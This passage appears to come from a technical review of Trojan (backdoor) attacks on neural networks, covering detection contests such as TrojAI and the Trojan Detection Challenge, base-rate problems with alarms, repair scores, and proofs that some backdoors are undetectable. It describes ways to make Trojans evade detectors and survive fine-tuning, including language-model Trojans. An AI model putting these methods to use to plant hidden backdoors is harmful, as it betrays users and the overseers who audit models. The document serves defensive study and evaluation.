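Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on Trojaned networks for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three reconstruct triggers, four detect poisoned examples or triggered inputs, and three repair the model. For each defence, they asked whether attacks with smaller footprints evaded it better.

A direct comparison would mislead because a weak attack tends to have a small footprint and a low success rate after the defence. The researchers therefore removed whatever the dataset and the original success rate could predict from both the footprints and the defence results, then correlated what remained.

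Defences mostly responded to the footprint they target. Trigger reconstruction methods such as Neural Cleanse were most closely associated with footprints in the input. Detectors of poisoned examples, such as SPECTRE, were associated with footprints in the features, and repair methods, such as CLP, with footprints in the weights. No footprint measure predicted evasion of all ten defences.

This result supports looking in more than one place, but the individual associations are weak evidence. Ten defences and 16 measures make 160 combinations, tested on at most 38 networks from ten attacks. At the usual 5% significance level, about eight combinations would look significant by chance. Some agreement also follows from how the defences work. For example, CLP removes channels with high bounds, and the highest bound is one of the measures for the weights.

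### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Correlations among existing attacks describe what attackers have tried so far. BppAttack's design focused on the image, so its footprint in the weights may be large only because nobody tried to reduce it. None of the ten attacks was designed to minimise all three footprints at once. Grond came closest, combining a faint trigger with limits on sensitive channels, and it had the most balanced results. But it requires control of training and was less reliable outside CIFAR-10.

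Correlations across a mixed collection can also change when researchers divide it into groups. Reese and colleagues describe a test in which a simple classifier looked for active Trojans in the internal representations of 40 language models. Across all the Trojans, detection and attack success correlated at 0.82. The correlation was 0.48 among Trojans trained with the attacker's output directly after the trigger, and −0.20 among those trained with it at a random later point. The relation between input and weights could likewise differ within each family of attacks, but ten attacks are too few to tell.

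TrojanZoo provides an earlier example of an apparent trade-off that one attack largely avoided. Pang and colleagues found that most attacks became less effective as their triggers became more transparent, especially on complex images. With a 3 × 3 patch at 80% transparency on CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded on 72.4% of triggered images and IMC on all of them. On ten classes of ImageNet, with larger images and a 7 × 7 patch, BadNets succeeded on 11.4%, about the rate expected by chance, and IMC on 96.6%. A researcher testing only BadNets and similar attacks might have concluded that nearly transparent patches could not work on such images.

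Pang and colleagues also found that attackers could greatly increase attack success with a small loss of benign accuracy. By their measurements, the internal footprint was harder to remove. They compared the most active neurons for clean and triggered inputs on a scale from 0 (the same neurons) to 1 (none in common). A clean model scored 0.03, and Trojaned models scored between 0.54 and 0.65. ABE, an attack that trains the model to represent clean and triggered inputs alike, scored lowest, but its model still used largely different neurons for triggered inputs.

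Tajalli and colleagues' results suggest that hiding a Trojan inside the network makes it less reliable. In the input, they found almost no trade-off between footprint and success, since BppAttack and DFBA had the smallest footprints and could succeed on nearly every image. In the features, an Adap-Patch network had the smallest footprint but only 41.6% success. In the weights, the two best compromises among networks with small footprints were Grond networks with 76.6% and 92.9% success. Networks with success close to 100% left larger footprints in both the features and the weights.

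There is also a theoretical argument that every Trojan must leave some trace, because a Trojaned model computes a different function from a clean one and so must have different weights. But a defender who has only the Trojaned model cannot measure that difference, and many clean models also differ from one another.

### Behaviour as a limit on detection

A team at Indiana University, whose work Reese and colleagues include in the TrojAI report, analysed detectability without dividing it into input, features and weights. They treated the ordinary task and the Trojan's task as probability distributions over inputs and outputs. The task distance *d* is the total variation distance between these distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In this analysis, a smaller distance makes a Trojan harder to detect.

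Let Pr(B) be the probability of an input on which the trigger would work. The team proved that

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B),

as long as κβ is at least 1. Here β describes how much weight the Trojan's task gives to triggered inputs, relative to how common the untriggered originals are in ordinary data. κ is how many times more common those originals are than the triggered inputs in ordinary data. Δ measures how much the outputs on triggered inputs differ between the two tasks, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

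Suppose the trigger works on 90% of inputs, β is 0.05 and κ is 1,000. Then Z is about 1.04, and the distance is between 4.2% and 4.3%. If the trigger works on only 9% of inputs, with the same β and κ, the distance falls to about 0.4%.

The analysis implies that an attacker can make a Trojan harder to detect by narrowing the conditions under which it works and limiting its side effects. Pr(B) is larger when slightly altered triggers also activate the Trojan, and unintended changes on ordinary inputs increase β. Hiding the Trojan this way need not make it more visible elsewhere, but it does make it less reliable, because a narrow Trojan will fail more often if a camera or file format alters the trigger.

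The team's analysis contains no experiments testing this prediction. It also concerns a model's behaviour, so it does not rule out obvious traces in the weights. For instance, the Lazarus edits to language models stayed inactive without the trigger, but a classifier could find most of them in the weights.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need a high success rate if many people use the model or the trigger appears repeatedly. A Trojan that works 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. Excluding every attack below 60% success makes sense when comparing reliable attacks, but it also excludes some that could be useful to an attacker.

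The TrojAI programme tested whether Trojans with lower attack success escape detectors built for more successful ones. It measured detection by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In question-answering models, most of the weaker Trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the programme's measure of attack success, compared with the more than 0.75 required in the original test. Most detectors did slightly worse on the weaker Trojans, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

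Results for large language models were less encouraging. Four detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the original test, in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models where no trigger exceeded 95%, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The exact scores are uncertain with only 12 models, but a perfect score on reliable Trojans does not guarantee detection of weaker ones.

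Together, the two tests show that low success alone does not make a Trojan undetectable. Its effect on detection depends on the model and the detector, so researchers need to test weak Trojans separately rather than treat them all as failures.

### A standard for reporting stealth

Tajalli and colleagues propose that every attack paper report what the attacker controls, the poisoning rate, benign accuracy and attack success rate. A paper that claims stealth should also specify where it measured the Trojan's footprint. If it claims stealth in general, it should report at least one measure each for the input, the features and the weights.

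They recommend measuring pixel-level and perceptual distances for the input. For the features, they recommend a measure of overall separation, along with CDBI if the poisoned examples might split by class. For the weights, they recommend measuring how strongly channels respond to the trigger and how much influence those channels have. They have released their code and many of the Trojaned networks so that other researchers can add attacks and measures.

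The standard would make claims easier to compare, but its current measures come from a narrow setting. The study's images are at most 80 × 80 pixels, and most of its networks are convolutional. Feature rankings of eight attacks agreed well between ResNet18 and VGG16, another convolutional network, with a Kendall correlation of 0.73, meaning that about 86% of pairs of attacks came in the same order. With ViT-Small, a transformer, the correlation was 0.35, or about 68% of pairs, partly because some attacks hardly worked on it. The standard has no weight measures for transformers yet, so a paper on a language model could not meet it in full.

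Nearly all the measures also require the trigger or the poisoned examples, which a defender normally doesn't have. Tajalli and colleagues advise against combining the measures into a single score because attackers could optimise against any fixed list of them.

To test whether the trade-off is necessary, researchers would need to try to reduce all three footprints together while keeping attack success constant, then check the result with measures they had not used in training. They would also need several training runs for each setting, since success rates can vary widely between random seeds.

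## What detection contests showed and why their scores do not carry over

Researchers who propose a detector usually also choose the models they test it on. In a contest, one group trains clean and Trojaned models and keeps them hidden, and other groups submit detectors to run on them. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran the largest contest, TrojAI, with rounds from June 2020 to December 2024.

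According to IARPA's public *TrojAI* page, the programme aimed to develop software that could quickly and reliably scan a finished model before anyone deployed it. The page gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but that an attacker has trained to label anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The evaluators, led by the American standards institute NIST, trained 19,264 models, grouped into 27 datasets, and about half of the models were Trojaned. They included roughly 6,900 models for text tasks such as sentiment classification, 6,800 image classifiers, 2,600 cybersecurity models, 1,900 game-playing agents and 900 object detectors. Only 194 were large language models, but they took up a quarter of the storage.

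Contestants had to allow for many kinds of trigger. Some worked only on one source class, in one part of the picture or in one colour, and a model could contain up to four triggers. In object detection, a trigger could make the model miss one zebra but still detect the others in the photograph.

In most rounds, the evaluators published a training set of models, scored submissions on a hidden test set, and kept a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program, which the evaluators ran on machines without an internet connection. This kept people from inspecting the test models and solving the problem by hand. The training sets shrank from 1,000 models in the first round to 12 in a language-model round in 2024, because a real defender may have few examples.

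At first, TrojAI ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability *p* that a model is Trojaned, and *y* is 1 for a Trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

A detector that always answers 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of half that, 0.345. Confident mistakes receive large penalties. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.30 for an answer of 0.9 and 6.91 for an answer of 0.999. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues say that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and avoiding extreme answers.

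TrojAI later switched from cross-entropy to ROC-AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks Trojaned models above clean ones. A detector can do much better on one measure than on the other. In the second image round, a detector from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, which is better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times that of always giving a probability of 0.5.

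### Scores by round

In the first four image rounds, the best detectors based on trigger inversion had ROC-AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93. In the five text rounds of 2021 and early 2022, the best scored between 0.92 and 0.95. For later rounds, Reese and colleagues also give results for weight analysis. The table takes the best score from their chapter on each approach:

| Task and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
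|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detection, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
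| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. The table only partly supports this. Inversion was clearly ahead in the second object-detection round, but weight analysis was ahead in image classification, and several rounds were nearly tied. The term "trigger inversion" also only loosely describes SRI International's method in the rounds with game-playing agents, which measured how strongly small changes in an agent's observations affect its choices and didn't reconstruct a trigger.

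The perfect score for language models needs the most careful interpretation. BAIT, from a team at Purdue University, was one of the detectors that achieved it. It searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one very likely. BAIT therefore tries every item in the model's vocabulary as the first word and checks whether one continuation stays unusually probable across many ordinary prompts.

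The Trojans in that round were well suited to this kind of search because they used fixed triggers and fixed responses. The models had memorised the responses so thoroughly that they would also output the triggers. For instance, when a prompt contained "mercury", one model would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". TrojAI later trained models to answer a question correctly and then switch to an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. A perfect score on Trojans with fixed responses is weak evidence that a detector would find Trojans like these.

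The hidden test set contained only 12 language models. If six were Trojaned, a detector that found all six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. The results are also dated. The largest models in the programme had nine billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues point out that the programme ended before open-weight reasoning models and agents appeared.

### Moving a detector to a new task

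A good score on one kind of model was often a poor predictor of the score on another. Reese and colleagues found that the general approach might carry over, but each new domain required a lot of extra work.

Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method, can change a pixel's colour a little at a time, but one word can't be gradually changed into another. For text models, the Purdue team built PICCOLO, which replaces an unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The search can adjust these probabilities gradually and then look for words that the model is especially sensitive to. PICCOLO had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models from three text rounds and two other attacks.

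Object detectors were slow to scan because a single image contains many candidate boxes and a trigger might affect any of them. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners took 50 hours on average. The Purdue team therefore wrote another program, ODSCAN, which finished in a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising boxes.

Scores could fall even when the task stayed the same. A linear classifier applied to model weights had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 in the first object-detection round and 0.52, close to chance, in the second. The first round used two architectures and one dataset, while the second used three architectures and several datasets. The classifier had probably learned what Trojans looked like in a narrow set of models.

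The evaluators tested this problem by running detectors from each of the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from the other two. The ARM-UCSD team's third-round detectors did well on that round but poorly on the second and fourth. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team improved over time, and some of its fourth-round detectors also worked well on the second round and reasonably well on the third. Reese and colleagues call this a success for the programme, though it is a modest one because all three rounds involved image classification.

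They also looked for overfitting, in which a detector memorises its training models instead of learning general signs of a Trojan. In the fourth round, three early Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submissions scored very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the target. Test scores were not noticeably better than holdout scores, so there was no sign that teams had overfitted to the test set by submitting repeatedly. This supports the ranking within a round, but it does not show how well the detectors would work on models made in some other way.

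The evaluators then asked which properties of a model, such as its architecture or trigger size, determined whether a detector classified it correctly. This was hard because about 50 properties varied in each round on average. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be more than 10¹⁵ combinations, but a typical round contained only a few hundred models. Simple plots missed interactions between properties, and a later method failed to reproduce the results of the evaluators' earlier statistical analysis.

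They settled on training a decision tree to imitate each detector's pattern of right and wrong answers. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, to estimate how much each property mattered. These estimates can suggest where a detector is unreliable within the range a round covered, but not how it will perform on an architecture or a trigger that the round left out.

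### The Trojan Detection Challenge and evasive Trojans

TrojAI's evaluators planted the Trojans themselves, so the attacks did not respond to the detectors that teams submitted. By contrast, in a contest at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, some teams designed Trojans to escape existing detectors, and others then tried to find them (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). Seventy teams made 1,210 submissions.

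The main detection track used 3,000 networks trained on four standard image datasets, and half of the networks were Trojaned. The organisers had already made these Trojans harder to find by keeping the Trojaned networks close to clean ones. In another track, teams had to name the target class, and in a third they had to mark where the trigger patch was. The organisers scored locations by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true patches share divided by the total area they cover.

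| Track | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Trojans | ROC-AUC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Naming the target class | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locating the trigger | IoU | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Creating evasive Trojans | Highest detector ROC-AUC (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Detecting evasive Trojans | ROC-AUC | 60.3% | 100% |

The winners beat the baselines, well-known detectors such as Neural Cleanse and MNTD, by a wide margin. The Exness team won the detection track with a simple weight analysis that trained a classifier on summary statistics for each layer. Locating the trigger was much harder. An IoU of 28.4% corresponds to two patches of equal size overlapping by about 44%. A detector may therefore be nearly perfect at identifying networks that contain Trojans and still give its user a poor idea of what the trigger is.

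In the evasive track, each team submitted 200 Trojaned networks for recognising handwritten digits. Every Trojan had to work on more than 97% of triggered images. Three detectors were then tested on how well they could distinguish these networks from clean ones. Although one of them, MNTD, was trained on the submitted networks themselves, it did no better than chance on the winning teams' networks.

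However, a flaw in the scoring let teams lower their score further by pushing the other two detectors' ROC-AUC below 50%. A defender could exploit this by swapping a detector's "clean" and "Trojaned" answers, which would turn a ROC-AUC of 30% into 70%. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winners still beat the baseline attack after allowing for this.

For the final round, the organisers used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, to plant Trojans in a collection of 1,000 networks that classify digits. Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS had ROC-AUCs between 49% and 60%, but two teams' detectors reached 100%. A Trojan that escapes existing detectors can thus be easy for a new one to find. Mazeika and colleagues think it may be difficult to plant a Trojan without changing a network's parameters noticeably, which would help defenders.

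However, the contest also favoured the defenders by letting them move last, since they knew that the networks contained evasive Trojans and could design new detectors in response. Outside a contest, the attacker can often move last by studying a published detector before releasing a model. One of the top teams trained a classifier on network parameters, which requires labelled examples that a defender facing an unfamiliar attack would not have. The final round also used only small networks for a simple task.

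A technique that helped in one contest could be useless or harmful in the other. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), a paper on the linear classifier from the TrojAI rounds, stresses that sorting the weights in each layer helps when networks start from random weights, as those in the 2022 challenge did. Sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for the digit networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 for transformers that recognised traffic signs.

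The networks in TrojAI's September 2022 image round started from pretrained models, so their neurons were already in a similar order. Reese and colleagues found that sorting lowered ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. For the whole round, however, they list 0.99 both with and without sorting, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A user would still need to know how a model was initialized to choose between the detector versions with and without sorting.

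The challenge's 2023 edition moved to language models and to recovering their triggers. The Purdue team later used target sentences from that edition to test BAIT on its own models.

### Natural Trojans and the meaning of a false alarm

Contest organisers label a model "clean" if nobody planted a Trojan in it, but such a model can still contain a natural Trojan. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model trained on images in which cows mostly appear on grass. The model learns to rely on the grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger.

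False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Some detectors flagged models that made a lot of mistakes, and others found a small patch that changed the prediction even though no attacker had planted it. To limit these false alarms, the evaluators trained their models for high accuracy and made them more robust to adversarial examples. These precautions helped to isolate planted Trojans, but they made the contest's clean models unlike many that people download, so clean models from other sources may set off more false alarms.

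A patch's success rate doesn't always distinguish planted Trojans from natural ones. In object detection, the Purdue team found that patches could have success rates above 50% in models that nobody had attacked, while the triggers ODSCAN reconstructed from Trojaned models often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. A threshold anywhere in that range would miss planted Trojans, flag natural ones, or both, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each bounding box.

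Another Purdue method, Ex-Ray, compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes a face-recognition model mistake Alex for Brian. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two men, make the model confuse each with the other. If the men differ mainly in their noses, these neurons will mostly represent noses. Ex-Ray then repeats the comparison between pictures of Alex with and without the patch. If the patch mostly changes the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

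Adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. Ex-Ray removes false alarms, so natural triggers must have caused a large share of these scanners' errors. Natural triggers were especially common in the second image round, whose models had no adversarial training.

Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the user wants to know. A buyer who suspects a supplier of sabotage needs to distinguish planted Trojans from accidental ones, and Ex-Ray helps with that. Someone installing the model in a vehicle should worry about both, and a filter that dismisses natural triggers could hide a real danger. A contest that counts every alarm on an unattacked model as an error measures only how well a detector identifies planted Trojans. Reese and colleagues note that some of the programme's methods can also find and fix ordinary safety flaws, which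 the contest scores did not reflect.

### What an alarm means outside a contest

Even with a clear definition of a false alarm, contest scores can mislead because about half the test models are Trojaned. In a public collection of models, the share is presumably far smaller. Let π be the share of models that are Trojaned, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate. The probability that a flagged model really is Trojaned is then

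πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

If a detector finds 90% of Trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones, about 95% of its alarms are correct in a contest where half the models are Trojaned. If the same detector scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is Trojaned, it finds 90 of the 100 Trojaned models but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct. No round was large enough to demonstrate a rate that low. The detection test in the 2022 challenge had about 500 clean networks, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false alarm rate of 0.6%. An evaluator would have to test about 3,300 clean networks without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09%.

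ROC-AUC can't fill this gap, because it averages over all thresholds. Two detectors that both score 0.95 can produce very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose the first ranks 95% of the Trojaned models above every clean model and the remaining 5% below them all, so it can find 95% of Trojans without a false alarm. If the second ranks 5% of the clean models above every Trojaned one, it would flag 4,995 clean models in the collection of 100,000 before its first Trojan.

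A second test can help. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with a fast analysis of their weights, then using trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones. If the second method has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it would still flag 81 of the 90 Trojaned models and about 250 of the 4,995 clean ones. About a quarter of the remaining alarms would be correct. Independence is doubtful, though, because a model with a strong natural Trojan might well fail both tests.

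### Removing a Trojan

A user who believes an alarm may not want to throw away an expensive model, so TrojAI added rounds in 2024 on removing Trojans. It scored the results by fidelity,

((A₀ − A₁) / A₀) × (C₁ / C₀),

where A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ measure how well the model does its ordinary work. For language models, the latter was the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If a Trojan's success falls from 80% to 20% and the MMLU score from 60% to 54%, fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. For a clean model, the first factor is simply 1.

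This rule rewards leaving clean models unchanged. In a leaderboard snapshot that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the average scores imply that 12 of the 21 test models were Trojaned. A program that returned every model unchanged would score 0 on those 12 and 1 on the other nine, for an average of 0.43. The best of the seven entries scored 0.52, and three scored below 0.43.

The best entry lowered the average attack success rate to 66%, from roughly 80% judging by the other figures. The entry that suppressed the Trojans most lowered it to about 41%, but its models' MMLU scores fell to 25%, the level of random guessing on four-option questions. These results fit Reese and colleagues' conclusion that removing Trojans completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. A repair that appears to work may still leave some Trojan behavior behind, and the user usually lacks the trigger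 needed to check.

### TrojAI's recommendations and the evidence for them

Reese and colleagues advise organisations not to rely on any single safeguard. They recommend selecting data carefully, keeping records of where a model came from, filtering inputs and monitoring during use. The contest results support this advice, since the best approach changed from round to round and no detector worked everywhere.

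The contest results also directly support keeping records of a model's origin. In the August 2022 object-detection round, the linear classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 with a reference model's weights subtracted and 0.90 without. In the August 2023 question-answering round, the figures were 0.97 and 0.90. For the game-playing agents, the reference model made no difference.

They also recommend that a specialist team or certification body test models before critical use. The contests support testing, but not certification based on a scan alone. A certifier would need error rates for the particular kind of model, and the failures between rounds show how quickly those rates can become unreliable.

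Reese and colleagues go further on language models, saying that subtle new triggers make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. The programme's own evidence is more mixed, since its detectors did very well on fixed triggers and responses. Abstract triggers, such as a topic of conversation, are more concerning because a search over words may never test the right concept. Infeasibility is plausible for unrestricted searches, but a contest with 194 language models can't establish it in general.

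They call for benchmarks that test how methods transfer across architectures and domains, and for studies of defences that have few clean examples, or no examples containing the trigger. The results most strongly support the call for transfer benchmarks. An informative benchmark would withhold whole architectures and attack families from the training set, not just individual models. It would also include several thousand ordinary clean models, so that evaluators could measure false alarm rates well below 1%, and it would report natural Trojans separately from other false alarms.

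## When detection is provably infeasible

Contests can show that existing detectors miss a Trojan, but a better detector may find it later. A proof that detection is infeasible has to cover every possible detector, including those not yet invented. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, took the definitions and methods for such proofs from cryptography.

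### Defining an undetectable Trojan

The definition describes a game. A referee tosses a coin and hands the detector either a clean model or a Trojaned one, and the detector has to classify it. If TPR is the share of Trojaned models it flags and FPR the share of clean models it flags, its advantage is

Adv = |TPR − FPR|.

A detector that flags 97% of Trojaned models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92. One that flags 60% of both has an advantage of 0, because its alarms don't help tell them apart. In a game where half the models are Trojaned, a detector with advantage Adv is right (1 + Adv)/2 of the time, so one with an advantage of 0.12 is right 56% of the time.

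A Trojan is undetectable if every efficient test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, which rules out trying every possibility. The usual cryptographic standard also requires the advantage to be negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power.

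Black-box undetectability covers detectors that can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box undetectability covers detectors that also have the complete model, including its weights. It is the stronger guarantee because anyone who has the weights can also run the model.

Both definitions depend on what counts as a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues define it as the output of a specified, honest training algorithm. Later work uses other baselines, which changes what the result means.

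### What a hardness assumption is

Nobody can currently prove outright that no efficient detector exists. Researchers instead assume that some well-studied problem is hard and prove, using a reduction, that an efficient detector could be used to solve it. The encryption that protects online payments rests on the same kind of assumption.

Some assumptions are safer than others. The first construction in the 2022 paper needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Another relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use such problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. If someone found a fast algorithm for the problem a proof relies on, that proof would no longer apply, though detection might still be difficult.

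### Trojans that work like a digital signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a signature check to any classifier. The model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the usual prediction, while an input with a valid signature gets the output the attacker chose.

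To find an input on which the Trojaned model and the original disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature, so an efficient test that found such an input would break the signature scheme. The two models therefore have practically the same accuracy, and no amount of ordinary testing will distinguish them. Even someone who has collected many triggered inputs cannot make a new one, a property the paper calls non-replicability.

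However, the guarantee holds only for black-box access. Someone who reads the weights still can't activate the Trojan but may notice that the model contains a signature check, which the construction does not hide.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning would therefore fail to repair it. But a user who tried to train such a network on a new task would notice that the training had no effect.

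### Trojans hidden in random numbers

The white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method that fills a network's only hidden layer with random weights and never trains them. Training adjusts only the output weights *wᵢ* in

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ),

where *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the random numbers. The attacker uses the correct algorithm and the correct data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can change any input slightly so that every cosine changes sign, which reverses the prediction.

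The proof shows that a working detector for these Trojans could also test whether a set of numbers contains the pattern. The tester would train a network with the numbers and run the detector on it. But distinguishing numbers with the pattern from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, so no efficient detector can work if those problems are hard. This holds even for a detector that has access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training.

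This Trojan is easy to copy because the attacker adds the same key to every input. Anyone who has the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover the key. The construction also covers a much narrower class of models than the signature scheme. Practical networks train all their layers, and the paper leaves open whether a Trojan in the initial random weights would survive that training.

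The results also limit robustness testing. Suppose an honest algorithm produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. An undetectable Trojan in such a classifier would give every input a misclassified neighbour, yet no efficient test could distinguish the Trojaned classifier from a robust one.

### Extending the proof to pretrained classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the white-box approach to image classifiers with many trained layers. Their proof relies on Sparse PCA, a problem that Goldwasser and colleagues had already used for a simpler network. The task is to decide whether a set of random vectors with *d* entries comes from

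N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

The first is noise with the same variance in every direction. The second has extra variance θ along a secret direction *v*, which has only *k* non-zero entries. The assumption is that no efficient test can tell them apart when *k* is at most about √d and θ grows more slowly than k√(log d / m), where *m* is the number of vectors.

Spectral methods look for the direction with the most variance. When there are as many vectors as dimensions, chance alone produces directions with up to four times the true variance, so a planted direction with 1.5 times the usual variance would not stand out. A detector with unlimited time could instead try every possible set of non-zero entries, but for d = 512 dimensions and k = 22 non-zero entries, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ sets.

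Nobody knows the distribution of weights in honestly trained networks, so Choudhary and colleagues constructed a clean baseline. Their reference model is a clean classifier with random noise added to some weights in its fully connected layers. The Trojaned model has the same kind of noise plus a sparse hidden signal. Adding Sparse PCA vectors to the original weights produces the reference model if the vectors are pure noise and the Trojaned model if they contain the signal. A detector that could distinguish the two models would solve Sparse PCA.

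*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that the noisy reference is not a naturally occurring model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the noise barely changes the model's behaviour and a sound detector must therefore pass the reference. In their tests, the original and reference models gave the same prediction on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

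The argument works against a detector that must be right about every conceivable clean model. It is less convincing for a model-sharing site, which only needs a detector that works on the models people upload. A scanner that recognised the added noise would flag the reference and Trojaned models equally, so it would have no advantage in the game, but it could still be useful in practice if honest suppliers rarely added such noise. The proof doesn't rule out such a scanner, and the experiments did not test one.

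### What the experiments found

Choudhary and colleagues tested three network designs on three datasets, with ten pairs of Trojaned and reference models for each combination. They used Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, all of which reconstruct triggers. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Detector | Trojaned models flagged | Reference models flagged | Highest advantage for one combination |
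|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.20 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.10 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.50 |

Chance could easily produce Neural Cleanse's highest advantage of 0.20 with ten pairs. In four of the nine combinations, Neural Cleanse flagged more reference models than Trojaned ones. UNICORN may have picked up a weak, inconsistent signal. Choudhary and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.12 and compare it with zero for random guessing. This comparison is slightly misleading because taking the absolute value turns chance differences in either direction into a positive average.

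Simply checking each model's accuracy might have done better. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference models averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, while the Trojaned models averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If accuracies are normally distributed, flagging any ResNet-18 below 85% would catch about 94% of the Trojaned models and almost none of the reference models. The defender would need labelled images and a good estimate of normal accuracy. The test would be less useful for vision transformers, whose accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points on every dataset.

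This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as layers become wider, but it suggests that the guarantee offers little protection at the sizes tested. The proof shows only that the advantage tends to zero, without giving a rate, so it provides no bound for a layer with 512 inputs. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than the negligible advantage in the signature construction.

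The attacker in this study has full control of the finished model's parameters. Contributing poisoned images to a dataset would not be enough. The Trojan is also less reliable on some tasks than others. The table gives its average success rate before and after 20 rounds of fine-tuning on a small clean set, about 500 images for CIFAR-10:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | German traffic signs |
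|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 99.5% → over 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| ViT-Small | 99.6% → over 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the Trojan in two cases and had almost no effect in three. It can also mislead the user. The ConvNet's benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one round, close to the original 80.2%, but the Trojan remained almost perfectly effective.

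### Strengthening a direction the network already has

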